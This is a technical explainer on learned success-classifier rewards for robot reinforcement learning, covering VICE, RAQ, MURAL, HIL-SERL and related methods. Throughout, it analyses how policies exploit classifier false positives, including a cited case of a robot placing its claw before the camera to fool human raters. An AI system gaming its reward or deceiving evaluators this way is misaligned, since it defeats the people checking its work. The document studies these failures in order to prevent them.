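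### Reward as the probability of an event

Let *e* = 1 mean that some event, such as "the object is at the goal", happens at a given step. VICE defines the reward as the log of the event's probability:

r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a).

Any reward with an upper limit can take this form. Subtracting that limit makes every reward zero or negative, so exp(*r*) is a valid probability. If all attempts have the same length, the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best.

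The user must also decide when the event should happen, a choice that Fu and colleagues call the *query*. ALL requires the event at every step, which suits balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from crashing. AT requires it at one set time, such as the end of the attempt. ANY requires it at least once, at any time, and suits most tasks that have an end point.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.5 at each of three steps in one attempt, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.99 in another. The first attempt scores higher under ALL, because its probabilities multiply to 0.125 and the second's to about 0.01. The second scores higher under ANY, because the event has a 0.992 probability of happening at least once (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01), compared with 0.875 in the first.

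To plan ahead, the learner needs these probabilities for the rest of the attempt. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the log-probability of satisfying the query from now on, after taking action *a* in state *s*. Let *V*(*s*) be the corresponding value before the choice of action, which combines the actions through *V*(*s*) = log ∫ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) d*a*. Write *p* for the event's probability now, *s*′ for the next state, and E for the average over possible next states. The backup equation for ALL, which computes a state's value from the values of its successors, is

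Q(s, a) = log p + log E[exp V(s′)].

The event must happen now and at every later step, so the probabilities multiply and their logs add. AT uses the same equation but counts log *p* only at the chosen time. For ANY, the equation is

Q(s, a) = log(p + (1 − p) × E[exp V(s′)]).

Either the event happens now, or it first happens later. The robot doesn't have to be told that the event has occurred, because the equation uses only the event's probability.

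Both equations are too optimistic when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to lead to a state where the event's probability is 1 or to one where it is 0.001. Averaging the probabilities and then taking the log gives about −0.7, while averaging the logs gives about −3.5. The first calculation would be appropriate only if the policy could choose to be lucky. To train the policy, Fu and colleagues therefore hold the environment's probabilities fixed and change only the policy's. They compute the event's log-probability along each attempt the policy makes, average over attempts, and add a bonus for varied actions.

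They first tested the queries with hand-written event probabilities that fell with distance from a target, so no classifier was involved. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner had to reach a position, and in Lobber, a robot arm had to throw a block to one. The distances to the target, averaged over five trials, were:

| Task and query | Average distance | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ALL | 1.33 | 2.01 |
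| HalfCheetah, ANY | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| Lobber, ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Lobber, ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The average distances are nearly equal, but the ANY policies came closer to the target at their best moment. This is expected, since ALL penalizes every step spent away from the target and ANY rewards one good approach. The evidence is thin, though. Something is wrong or unexplained in the HalfCheetah figures, because the closest distance (2.01) can't be greater than the average (1.33) over the same attempts. In Lobber, the gap of 0.11 is smaller than the spread of about 0.2 between trials.

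The query also affects how much a policy gains from a false positive. Under ANY, a single step with a mistaken score of 0.99 gives the whole attempt a score of at least 0.99, whereas under ALL the policy would need a false positive at every step.

### Fresh negatives in every round

When nobody can write the event probability by hand, VICE learns it with GAIL's training loop, using the user's success examples as the positives. The negatives are still the current policy's states and actions. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D) under the chosen query. The discriminator has the same form as AIRL's, and Eysenbach and colleagues regard VICE as AIRL with a different kind of positive example.

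Retraining corrects false positives, as it does in GAIL. If VICE had trained the Berkeley arm, it would have used images of the arm's odd movement as negatives in the next round of training, and the movement would soon have stopped earning reward.

VICE corrects an error only after the policy has exploited it, and the error can return if the discriminator is trained only on the latest batch. Luo and colleagues describe a version that guards against this by adding every state the policy has visited to the negatives. Retraining also can't separate a failure from a success that looks identical. If the gripper hides the object in some success images, a policy can hide it too without succeeding, and the same image then appears under both labels.

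The theory behind the loop is also approximate. Fu and colleagues derive the discriminator as if training the policy did not change the distribution of states it visits. But that distribution shifts in every round, and they acknowledge that this biases the negatives.

### The comparison with a frozen classifier

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to reach a goal, and the policy saw only a 64-by-64-pixel image from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 meters away. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a goal using camera images and its joint positions.

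The frozen classifier was trained only once, to separate the success examples from an equal number of states visited by a random policy. A third set of policies was trained on the true binary reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five trials, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
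|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE came closer to the goal than the frozen classifier on every task. The Maze result is weak evidence, because the gap of 0.15 is smaller than the spread within either method. On Ant and Pusher the difference is much too large to be noise. With the frozen classifier, the ant finished about as far from the goal as it had started.

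VICE's results were almost the same with the ANY query, at 0.23, 0.62 and 0.11. The frozen classifier's results also barely changed on Maze and Pusher, but on Ant its final distance rose to 3.93, farther from the goal than the starting point. This would fit the idea that ANY makes brief false positives more valuable, but the rise could easily be chance, since the standard deviation was 1.56 over five trials.

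The last column of the table suggests that exploitation doesn't explain the whole gap. The true binary reward has no false positives, yet VICE still beat it clearly on Pusher and, on average, on Ant. So VICE must also have made the task easier to learn. An ant that starts 3 meters from the goal gets no binary reward until it happens to reach the goal region. A discriminator can guide the search by giving some reward to states that partly resemble success. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances from arm to object and from object to goal. That reward requires the object's exact position, which is usually unavailable outside a simulator.

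The frozen classifier may therefore have failed either by giving high scores to failures, which the policy then exploited, or by giving nearly everything a low score, which left the policy without guidance. Comparing the classifier's scores with the true distances at the end of training would show which happened, but the published results include only the distances. On Pusher, the frozen classifier's five runs ended at almost the same distance, which may mean that the arm hardly moved the object. If so, a lack of guidance is at least as likely an explanation as exploitation.

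The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. A random policy rarely gets near the goal, so the frozen classifier had few or no hard negatives. *PAKT* trained its frozen classifier more carefully, using about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images for each assembly task and deliberately including half-inserted parts and contact with the wrong slot. The simulated comparison shows that VICE beats a classifier trained on random failures, but it doesn't show how VICE would compare with one like *PAKT*'s.

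### When the reward isn't smooth

A discriminator gives almost no partial credit if it perfectly separates the success examples from the policy's states. *MURAL* shows that standard ways of smoothing the classifier can make matters worse by rewarding the wrong states. In maze experiments, VICE rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal, and the policy got stuck at walls it should have gone around.

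*MURAL* keeps VICE's loop but changes how the classifier computes its score. It scores a state by comparing how well the classifier could fit the data with that state labelled a success and with it labelled a failure. One of the labels conflicts with the existing data if the state is familiar, but both fit easily if it is unfamiliar, so the score is close to 0.5. This encourages the policy to explore. Computing the score exactly would mean retraining the classifier twice for every state, so *MURAL* trains a network that can approximate each result with a single update. In tests on mazes, robot arms, a walking ant and a robotic hand, the policy generally learned faster than with VICE.

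In effect, *MURAL* deliberately gives every unfamiliar state a mild false positive. This works because visiting a state turns it into a negative example, so the undeserved reward soon disappears. It would be reckless with a frozen classifier, which would not learn from the visits.

Eysenbach and colleagues found similar limits on harder tasks. With 200 success examples per task, VICE made no progress on simulated bin picking or hammering. It did solve a very simple reaching task, so a programming error probably doesn't explain the failures. Their own method solved the harder tasks by training a classifier to predict *future* success directly, so that a state several steps before the goal is scored by how likely success is to follow.

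### Real successes among the negatives

Like GAIL, VICE labels the policy's successes as negatives, so more and more of its labels are wrong as the policy improves.

*MURAL* gives a formula that makes the effect easy to see. It applies to *MURAL*'s classifier in the simplified case where every state has its own separate parameter. If a state appears *G* times among the success examples and the policy has visited it *N* times, its score is

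(G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

Compare a falsely accepted state, which never appears among the examples, with a real success that appears ten times.

| Policy's visits | False positive (G = 0) | Real success (G = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The false positive's score collapses almost at once, as intended. The real success's score falls more slowly and always stays higher. But after 98 visits it is only 0.10, while a state the policy has never visited still scores 0.50, so the policy has an incentive to leave a real success and try something new. Drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives for training, as *MURAL* does, limits the fall. The score of a success then depends on its share of the positives and its share of the negatives, and settles near 0.5 if the policy visits successes in the same proportions as they appear in the examples.

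The incentive to move on is sometimes harmless or even useful. Eysenbach and colleagues tested their own method, which also treats the policy's data as negatives, on a navigation task with two groups of success states. When trained on a fixed set of movements, the policy went straight to the nearer group. When they kept adding data from the current policy, it learned to visit both groups, probably because frequent visits to one had lowered that group's score. Visiting both is useful if the user wants variety, but it is wasteful if reaching the nearest success state is enough.

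In other cases the mislabeling damages the policy, as it did with GAIL. Xu and Denil's reward model for lifting uses a discriminator to switch the reward off in unfamiliar states. They also tried a version in which the discriminator treated all the policy's states as negatives. The policy improved at first and then got worse, and the predicted rewards were far too low. Without the discriminator, the policy did about as badly, but the predicted rewards were far too high.

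Xu and Denil propose treating the policy's states as unlabeled. Another solution is to find out which attempts really succeeded. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a reward model on the policy's attempts and their true final outcomes, so real successes count as successes, and lets the model adapt as the policy improves. But a person or an automated system must check how each attempt ended, and avoiding that work was a large part of VICE's appeal.

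### What the success examples leave out

A set of success examples contains no information about how often their collector tried each way of succeeding. Eysenbach and colleagues show that VICE's reward depends on this missing information. The ratio that the discriminator estimates is

p(s | success)/q(s) = p(success | s) × u(s)/(p(success) × q(s)),

where *q*(*s*) is how often state *s* appears among the negatives and *u*(*s*) is how often the person collecting the examples visited it. The ratio tracks the probability of success only if *u* and *q* are the same, meaning that the person and the robot visit states equally often.

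Suppose a person collects 100 examples of a tidy room. In 90 of them the objects are on an eye-level shelf because that is convenient for them, and in the other 10 the objects are on a low shelf. Both shelves count fully as success. If the robot has used both equally often, the ratio of examples to robot visits is nine times higher for the eye-level shelf, a difference of about 2.2 in the log reward. A small robot would then have a strong incentive to attempt the harder reach for no real benefit. Retraining lowers the score of whichever shelf the robot overuses, but it pushes the robot toward the person's 90-to-10 split, which the task doesn't require.

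### The cost in data

With VICE, the user doesn't have to demonstrate the task but must supply many examples of the outcome. Pusher used 10,000, which are easy to produce in a simulator but would be tedious to photograph in a laboratory. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* gives the usual number for image-based tasks as around 50,000. With only a few positive examples, the discriminator can memorize them and reject every success that looks slightly different.

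The original method also requires an action with each success example, because its discriminator uses the policy's action probabilities. A photograph of a finished task contains no action, so it is not enough on its own. The method needs a lot of practice, and its settings for Ant and Pusher use 10 million steps per run (1,000 rounds with batches of 10,000 steps). Later work adapted VICE to real robots by reusing old data and occasionally asking a person for labels.

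Many robot projects never retrain the classifier. The software package from Luo and colleagues includes VICE as an option, but in their experiments they used an ordinary classifier for routing a cable and moving objects between bins, and a reward based on the robot's position for inserting a circuit-board component. *PAKT* also freezes its classifier before the policy starts training. Freezing the classifier is reasonable in assembly work, where people can predict most near misses and stage them for the camera.

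## Real robots that ask a person to check likely successes

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, by Singh and four colleagues, made VICE practical on a real robot. Their version needs far fewer success images, far less practice and no recorded actions. The robot reuses old experience and occasionally shows a person an image to ask whether the task is done.

### Which image to ask about

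The team called the part that questions a person reinforcement learning with active queries, or RAQ. It starts from an ordinary success classifier and uses log *p* as the reward. At fixed intervals, the program picks one state that the robot has visited since the last query, and a person labels it as a success or a failure. The program adds the label to the training data and fine-tunes the classifier, then the robot resumes practice.

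RAQ has a person label the state with the highest *p*. A common alternative is to pick the state the classifier is least sure of, where *p* is closest to 0.5, but the team found that this didn't work very well. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, but it must not reward failures, and only states it scores as successes can be false positives. Training also steers the policy toward high-scoring states, so errors there do the most damage.

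Suppose the robot has recently visited two doubtful states. In one, a mug sits on the edge of its coaster and *p* is 0.5. In the other, the arm is in an odd pose and *p* is 0.97. Labeling the first would sharpen the boundary between success and failure. But the reward is −0.69 for the first and −0.03 for the second, so training pushes the policy toward the odd pose, and a "failure" label there removes the incentive. If the top-scoring state is a real success, the label is still useful, because successes are rare early in training.

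Each label also affects the rewards for past attempts, because the robot stores the states and actions without rewards and the learner recomputes the rewards with the current classifier. Correcting a false positive therefore lowers the reward for earlier visits to similar states.

The rule has two weaknesses. The robot rarely asks about a success with a low score, so the rule does little about false negatives. The person also judges the same kind of camera image as the classifier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot that learned from human feedback to place its claw between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be grasping the object. This fooled people who saw only that camera's view. A person asked about such an image would confirm the false positive.

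### VICE with stored experience

The real robot asked for only one label per 250 or 500 steps, so learning from queries alone leaves most of the data unused. VICE uses every step as a negative example, but the original version was *on-policy*, meaning it learned only from the latest policy's attempts and then discarded them. The team rebuilt it around soft actor-critic, an *off-policy* algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

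The discriminator's negatives now come from the buffer too, so they reflect a mixture of past policies. Strictly, each one should be weighted by how likely the current policy is to produce it. The team left out this correction because earlier work on adversarial imitation, including that of Kostrikov and colleagues, had worked without it. The mixture even helps, because old exploits stay among the negatives.

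The success photographs don't include actions, so for each one the program samples an action that the current policy might take in that state. The reasoning is that by the end of training the policy acts as a successful expert would, so sampled actions and real ones lead to the same solution. This argument doesn't guarantee that training reaches that point.

In VICE-RAQ, the combined method, the robot asks a person about the state with the highest *f*, the part of the discriminator that serves as the reward. If the person confirms that the state is a success, its image joins the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because VICE already treats every visited state as a negative. Queries expose false positives in RAQ, but in VICE-RAQ they only add success images, which makes it harder for the discriminator to memorize the original few.

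A confirmed success also remains in the buffer as a negative, but the effect can be small. In the team's shortest experiment, with 80 initial images, 25 queries and 6,200 steps, a confirmed image was one of at most 105 positives and one of about 6,200 negatives. If training draws equally from both sets, the image appears as a success about 60 times as often as it appears as a failure. This advantage shrinks when the policy succeeds often and fills the buffer with similar images, which also serve as negatives.

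### Smoothing the reward with mixup

To keep the classifier's scores from jumping abruptly between failure and success, the team used *mixup*, a technique that trains the classifier on blends of images. It takes two images *s*₁ and *s*₂ with labels *y*₁ and *y*₂, picks a random λ between 0 and 1, and computes

s = λs₁ + (1 − λ)s₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

If λ is 0.7, *s*₁ is a success and *s*₂ is a failure, the blend gets the label 0.7. The cross-entropy loss for it is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7, so outputs near 0 or 1 raise the loss. The setting α controls how even the blends are. The team's simulations used α = 1, which makes every λ equally likely.

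In those simulations, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt performance on pushing a mug. One possible reason for the mixed result is that blending two images of the mug produces a faint mug in each place, rather than one mug halfway to the coaster. The classifier's scores can therefore change smoothly across blended images without changing smoothly as the mug moves.

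### Results in simulation and on the Sawyer arm

The simulations used 10 success images per task and five training runs per method. VICE-RAQ did best overall. On the door task it succeeded nearly 100% of the time in every run, while RAQ and off-policy VICE each worked in some runs and failed in others. Training with the frozen classifier nearly always failed, as did training on the true binary reward. Much of the difficulty evidently came from a lack of guidance, as in the original VICE experiments.

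The team then used a real Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints, and gave the policy only small camera images, not the arm's joint angles or position. The three tasks were to push a mug completely onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task came with 80 images of successful outcomes. The last four columns give success rates over 10 trials.

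| Task | Queries | Practice | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | Off-policy VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | about 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 50 | about 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book placing | 75 | about 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The difference between VICE-RAQ, with 30 successes out of 30, and the frozen classifier, with none, is convincing. The individual percentages are much less certain. A policy with a true success rate of 74% has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and the gap between 6 and 10 successes on the pushing task could be luck.

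Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. Off-policy VICE solved the simulated pushing task in all five runs but never succeeded at pushing on the real arm. The cause may be a difference between the simulator and the laboratory, or it may be one bad training run. Training several policies per method would show which, whereas testing the same policy more often would not.

On the draping task, the team also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The gripper moved straight to that position without draping the cloth over the box. The policy did well on the hand-written reward but failed at the task, so this kind of failure isn't limited to classifiers.

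### Goals with several valid end states

The robot could complete the book task by putting the book in any of the shelf's empty slots. Rewarding the robot for making its camera view match a single goal image would be simpler, but an image of the book in the left slot makes the right slot count as a failure, even when the book starts next to that slot. Averaging two goal images doesn't help, because the result shows half a book in each slot.

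A classifier can give both placements a high score, because the images it counts as successes can look quite different from one another. The 80 examples showed books in both positions, and the trained policy usually chose the nearer slot because rewards add up over time. If each step before insertion carries a penalty of 4 and each step afterwards carries almost none, reaching one slot in 20 steps gives a total penalty of 80, while reaching the other in 35 gives 140.

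The examples still have to cover every acceptable outcome. If all 80 had shown the book in the left slot, a correctly placed book on the right would probably have scored low, and the robot might never have asked a person to check it.

### One classifier per task

Later systems kept the learned reward but mostly stopped asking a person to check successes. In 2024, Luo and colleagues used frozen classifiers as rewards to train policies for routing a cable and for moving an object between bins. The policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Learning to route the cable took 31 minutes. The bin task took 105 minutes because the robot learned two policies, one to move the object and one to put it back, so that nobody had to reset the scene.

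*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* presents their next system, HIL-SERL, which trains a separate classifier for almost every task. A person collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in around five minutes. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 95% to 99% across tasks. The policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on every individual task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. After the robot had installed the memory card, drive and cable on a motherboard, the computer started up, which is a check on the true objective that doesn't involve the classifier.

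In the one exception, a person judged every attempt as the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower. The robot practiced for 10,000 steps at 20 steps per attempt, which required about 500 labels, compared with at most 75 on the Sawyer arm.

A frozen classifier failed in every trial on the Sawyer but succeeds here. No experiment isolates the cause, but the newer systems differ in several helpful ways. People choose the failure images with likely mistakes in mind. The robot works in a small area, often with wrist cameras that give a close view of the parts. It also starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, which make up half of every training batch, so the learner keeps training on real successes and has less need to explore unfamiliar states.

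The method has become fairly standard. *HACTS* (2025) used 200 success images and about 1,000 failure images for a robot that closes a trash bin. *PAKT* used more images per task and reached success rates of 98% to 100% on four assembly tasks, compared with 85% to 100% for HIL-SERL. Most of this gain seems to come from how the arm moves rather than from the classifier, because HIL-SERL did nearly as well with *PAKT*'s motor controller. Only one of the four tasks had more than one training run.

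### What a high threshold buys and costs

A high threshold, such as the 0.85 used in *PAKT*, makes sense because a robot produces many images per attempt and a single false positive can end the attempt with an undeserved reward.

Raising a classifier's threshold can make it a much better reward function even though it lowers its accuracy. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 a classifier accepts 2% of failure images and rejects 2% of success images, while at 0.85 it accepts only 0.1% of failures but rejects 20% of successes. On a test set with equal numbers of each, raising the threshold lowers accuracy from 98% to about 90%. But a ten-second attempt at ten images per second produces 100 images, and a failed attempt earns a reward if the classifier accepts any of them. If the errors are independent, this happens in 87% of failed attempts at the lower threshold and about 10% at the higher one.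 Real successes are still almost always rewarded at the higher threshold, because if the robot stays in the finished position for three images, the chance that all three are rejected is less than 1%.

In practice, the classifier's errors are not independent, because neighboring images look alike. A pose that mistakenly scores 0.9 will probably keep doing so for as long as the robot holds it. Raising the threshold removes acceptances with lower scores, but not high-scoring mistakes such as the Berkeley arm's false positive, which scored 1.0.

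The *franka walkthrough*, a guide to running HIL-SERL, therefore treats changing the threshold as a last resort. If the classifier rewards the robot for holding a memory card in the air, the guide advises first collecting more failure images of that situation, and perhaps adding a camera. A new threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while better data can reduce both. *PAKT* didn't compare 0.85 with other values, so there is no evidence that it is the best choice even for those four tasks. The number also doesn't carry over to other classifiers, because a score of 0.85 can mean different things in different networks.

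The software described in RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* sets probabilities below a threshold to 0. If it leaves the rest unchanged, the policy still has an incentive to raise probabilities that are already above the threshold, which it would not have with a 0-or-1 reward.

The main drawback of a threshold is slower learning, since partial progress gets no reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model that also rewards progress. In a test on a real robot, the policy trained with this model reached the target performance in 15 minutes, compared with about 45 minutes for a reward given only on success. Each method was run only once, so the threefold difference is only a rough indication. Rewarding progress also gives the policy more scores to exploit.

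### What human corrections add

HIL-SERL compensates for the sparse reward by letting a person take over the controls. When the robot gets stuck or is heading toward a failure, the operator steers it and then hands control back. The learner stores the operator's actions both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. Corrections are frequent at first and drop to almost none.

Human corrections made a large difference on hard tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the policy succeeded 48% of the time at inserting a memory card and never at assembling a car dashboard. With corrections and far fewer demonstrations, it reached 100% on both. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded. But 200 demonstrations were enough for 100% success at flipping an object in a pan, where correcting the robot in mid-motion is impractical. Corrections seem to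 matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees and would otherwise almost never reach a reward.

More intervention isn't always better. The HIL-SERL paper warns against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the learner then overestimates the value of earlier states that led to success only with a person's help. In *PAKT*, the operator guided the arm by hand instead of using a SpaceMouse. With the same motor controller, this cut interventions by 34% to 64%, and final success stayed about the same. These figures come from one trained operator, who knew which method was in use.

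Unlike a query, a correction changes what the robot does but leaves the classifier as it was. An operator may notice that the classifier rewarded an attempt that ended without an insertion, but steering the arm elsewhere doesn't remove the false positive. To fix that, someone has to collect new images and retrain the classifier.

*EvoHIL* (2026) brings that retraining back into the training run. The operator confirms successes as they happen, and the system updates the classifier from these confirmations. It never uses the classifier's own acceptances as labels, since a confident false positive could then reinforce itself as a training example. A new version is used only if it is accurate enough on images held back from training. To earn a reward without a person's confirmation, the robot must also keep the classifier's score above a high threshold for several images in a row, which filters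 out isolated errors. Because of these precautions, the classifier tends to underrate success, possibly more in some states than in others.

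## Learning what success means from a handful of examples

Training a separate classifier for every task takes a lot of work when a robot has many tasks. HIL-SERL's classifiers needed about 1,200 images each, and people had to guess which failures the robot would produce. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) needed only five images of success and no failures for a new task, because they reused labeled images from earlier tasks.

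### Learning from earlier tasks

An ordinary classifier can't learn what success means from five images of success alone, because labeling everything a success fits the data perfectly. The images also don't show which features matter. If a fork lies to the right of a plate in all five, the goal could be that arrangement, the color of the fork, or the position of the robot's arm.

*Meta-learning* trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. Xie and colleagues collected successes and failures for many tasks, then repeated these steps:

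1. Pick a task and draw five of its successes.
2. Start from shared parameters θ and take a gradient step that raises the classifier's scores on those five images. The result is a set of parameters θ′ for this task.
3. Test the classifier with θ′ on other images from the task, both successes and failures.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the cross-entropy loss in that test.

In symbols, θ′ = θ − α∇L(five successes; θ), where α is the step size, and training minimizes L(other images; θ′) summed over the tasks. Failures appear only in step 3. If the gradient step raised every image's score, the loss there would be high, so training favors a θ from which the step raises the scores of other successes but not of failures. For a new task, the user supplies five successes and the program carries out step 2.

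For arranging objects, the team used 122 training tasks, each with about 25 examples of success and 45 of failure. A task might require the first object to be to the left of the second. The arm's position varied at random, so the classifier could learn to ignore it.

The adapted classifier's scores were not always well calibrated, so the team set every score below a threshold to 0 and used the rest as the reward. They chose the threshold on separate validation tasks.

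### Planning and reinforcement learning with five images

On a real Sawyer arm, the classifier guided a planner instead of a trained policy. A video-prediction model generated the images that different action sequences might produce, the planner chose a sequence whose images the classifier scored highly, and the robot replanned as it moved. Because the planner also searches for high scores, it can find false positives, including predicted images that the robot could never produce.

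The team tested 20 arrangement tasks with objects absent from the training data. The classifier did much better than two simpler measures of success. These compared the current image with the example images, either pixel by pixel or through an autoencoder, a network that compresses images. With the simpler measures, the planner sometimes just moved the arm to where it was in an example image. About half of the classifier-guided failures on single tasks came from the planner or its video predictions. The most common failure involved unfamiliar objects nearby.

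The team used reinforcement learning for two simulated tasks. One was bending a rope into a given shape, tested on 30 shapes. The other was finding an object in VizDoom, a first-person 3D environment, where a person judged 45 trials.

| Source of the reward | Rope: median distance from goal shape | Navigation: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 0.54 | 33% |
| Autoencoder comparison | 0.59 | 44% |
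| Few-shot classifier | 0.27 | 77.8% |
| True distance | 0.16 | not tested |

The policy in the rope experiment also exploited the classifier. In most of the tasks where it did badly, it still earned high reward from the classifier. The threshold evidently didn't prevent this, perhaps because the policy could still gain by raising scores that were already above it. Xie and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier during reinforcement learning, as VICE does, but they didn't try it.

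### When the new task is unlike the old ones

Xie and colleagues expect meta-training to help little if the tasks have nothing in common. Their experiments don't test this, because the test tasks resembled the training tasks. The arrangement tasks used new objects but the same kind of goal, the rope shapes came from the same random procedure as the training shapes, and the navigation tasks put familiar objects in new combinations.

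Meta-training could even do harm, because it also teaches the classifier what to ignore. In the rope training data, color and position on the table never mattered. If a user then supplies five images of a rope lying straight along the table's left edge, the classifier would probably accept a straight rope anywhere. The five successes can't correct this, because none of them shows a straight rope in the wrong place. A few failures would help, but the method doesn't use any when it adapts to a new task.

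### Trying both labels

*MURAL* addresses the lack of guidance from an ordinary classifier when the policy is far from the success examples. Users supply 150 examples per task, but the policy starts far from all of them.

*MURAL*'s comparison of the two possible labels is called *conditional normalized maximum likelihood*. Let p₁ be the probability of success that the classifier gives a state after a fit with that state added as a success, and p₀ the probability of failure after a fit with it added as a failure. The reward is

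p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

If every state has its own parameter, this leads to the formula used earlier to show how VICE-style retraining lowers scores. Suppose a state appears *G* times among the success examples and *N* times among the policy's visits. The best fit for its success probability is simply the fraction of its labels that are successes. Adding one success gives

p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1).

Adding one failure instead makes the fraction of failures

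p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1).

The two add up to (N + G + 2)/(N + G + 1), so the reward is

(G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

For an unseen state, either label fits perfectly, so p₁ and p₀ are both 1 and the score is 1/2. For a state visited ten times without success, p₁ is 1/11 and p₀ is 1, so the score is 1/12. An ordinary fit would give that state 0, whether it had been visited once or a thousand times.

Each visit lowers an unsuccessful state's score, so the policy can earn more by going somewhere new.

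A neural network also generalizes between similar states. It scores an unfamiliar state higher if it resembles the success examples than if it resembles known failures, which guides exploration toward likely successes. To test the effect of this, the team shuffled a maze's coordinates so that neighboring positions no longer looked alike. The policy still solved the maze in most runs, unlike VICE, but the policy did better when the maze was unshuffled. In another test, the team removed the success examples from the two-label classifier, so that it measured only novelty, and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward. This combination performed poorly.

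### Making the calculation affordable

In the team's tests, the two full fits took 15 to 21 seconds per state, so 1,000 steps of practice would have taken four to six hours. Training one policy at that rate would take over a month, according to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021).

But the fits are all nearly the same, since each uses the existing data plus one extra example. *MURAL* therefore uses the same type of meta-learning as Xie and colleagues. From *n* data points it constructs 2*n* practice problems, each of which adds to the data a copy of one point, labeled as either a success or a failure. It then looks for starting parameters that one gradient step can bring close to the full fit. Scoring a new state takes one such step for each label.

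With 2,048 data points in batches of 32, the extra example would appear in only one batch out of 64. *MURAL* therefore puts it in every batch and reduces its weight to compensate.

Scoring a state now takes about 0.009 seconds. A round of 1,000 steps takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier. Taking one gradient step without the meta-training gave much worse policies.

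*MURAL*'s policies generally did as well as or better than policies trained on a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance. In one maze, the five success examples were all on the left, but the environment also gave rewards on the right, closer to the start. *MURAL*'s policy found those too, while VICE's went only to the left.

All of these experiments were simulations, and the classifiers received measurements such as coordinates and joint positions instead of camera images. Novelty is easier to interpret in coordinates than in images, where a new shadow could make a familiar failure look unfamiliar and give it an undeserved bonus.

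### Why this optimism requires retraining

A score of 1/2 is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a reinforcement learning algorithm treats it as half the reward for a certain success. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the reward is the score, without discounting. The goal matches ten success examples, so it scores 11/12, but reaching it takes 60 steps through familiar failures that score 1/12 each. Those 60 steps earn 5, and staying at the goal for the remaining 40 earns about 37, for a total of about 42. An unfamiliar arm pose next to the start scores 1/2, and holding it for the whole attempt earns 50.

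If the classifier is retrained, the 100 visits to the pose reduce its score to 1/102, so holding it again would earn about 1. If the classifier is frozen, holding the pose earns 50 every time, so the reward does not push the policy away from it.

A frozen classifier should therefore give unfamiliar states a low reward. Xu and Denil did this by setting the reward to zero outside the labeled data. A high threshold would have a similar effect on *MURAL*'s score. With *PAKT*'s cutoff of 0.85, an unseen state would get no reward, and a state the policy had never visited would need at least five matching success examples to get one. But the threshold also removes the incentive to explore.

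### Predicting future success directly

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, *recursive classification of examples*, has no separate reward function. Its classifier predicts future success from the current state and action, and the policy chooses actions that raise this prediction.

Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the probability of future success after action *a* in state *s*, with earlier success counting for more:

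F(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ × P(the task is solved k steps from now).

Now imagine training a classifier *C* to separate state-action pairs that lead to success from a random sample of all pairs. If the first group has a total weight equal to the overall probability of future success, the optimal classifier satisfies

C/(1 − C) = p(s, a | future success) × P(future success)/p(s, a).

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the probability of future success given *s* and *a*, so

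C/(1 − C) = F(s, a).

An output of 0.2 therefore means a future success probability of 0.25, and certain success corresponds to an output of only 0.5.

Nobody has labels showing which pairs lead to success, so the method infers them from the next step. The future success probability obeys

F(s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(solved now) + γ × E[F(s′, a′)],

where *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The program labels success examples 1, with weight 1 − γ. For every other step it computes *w* = *C*/(1 − *C*) at the next state and uses the label γ*w*/(1 + γ*w*), with weight 1 + γ*w*. If γ is 0.99 and the next state's output is 0.2, then *w* is 0.25 and the label is 0.198.

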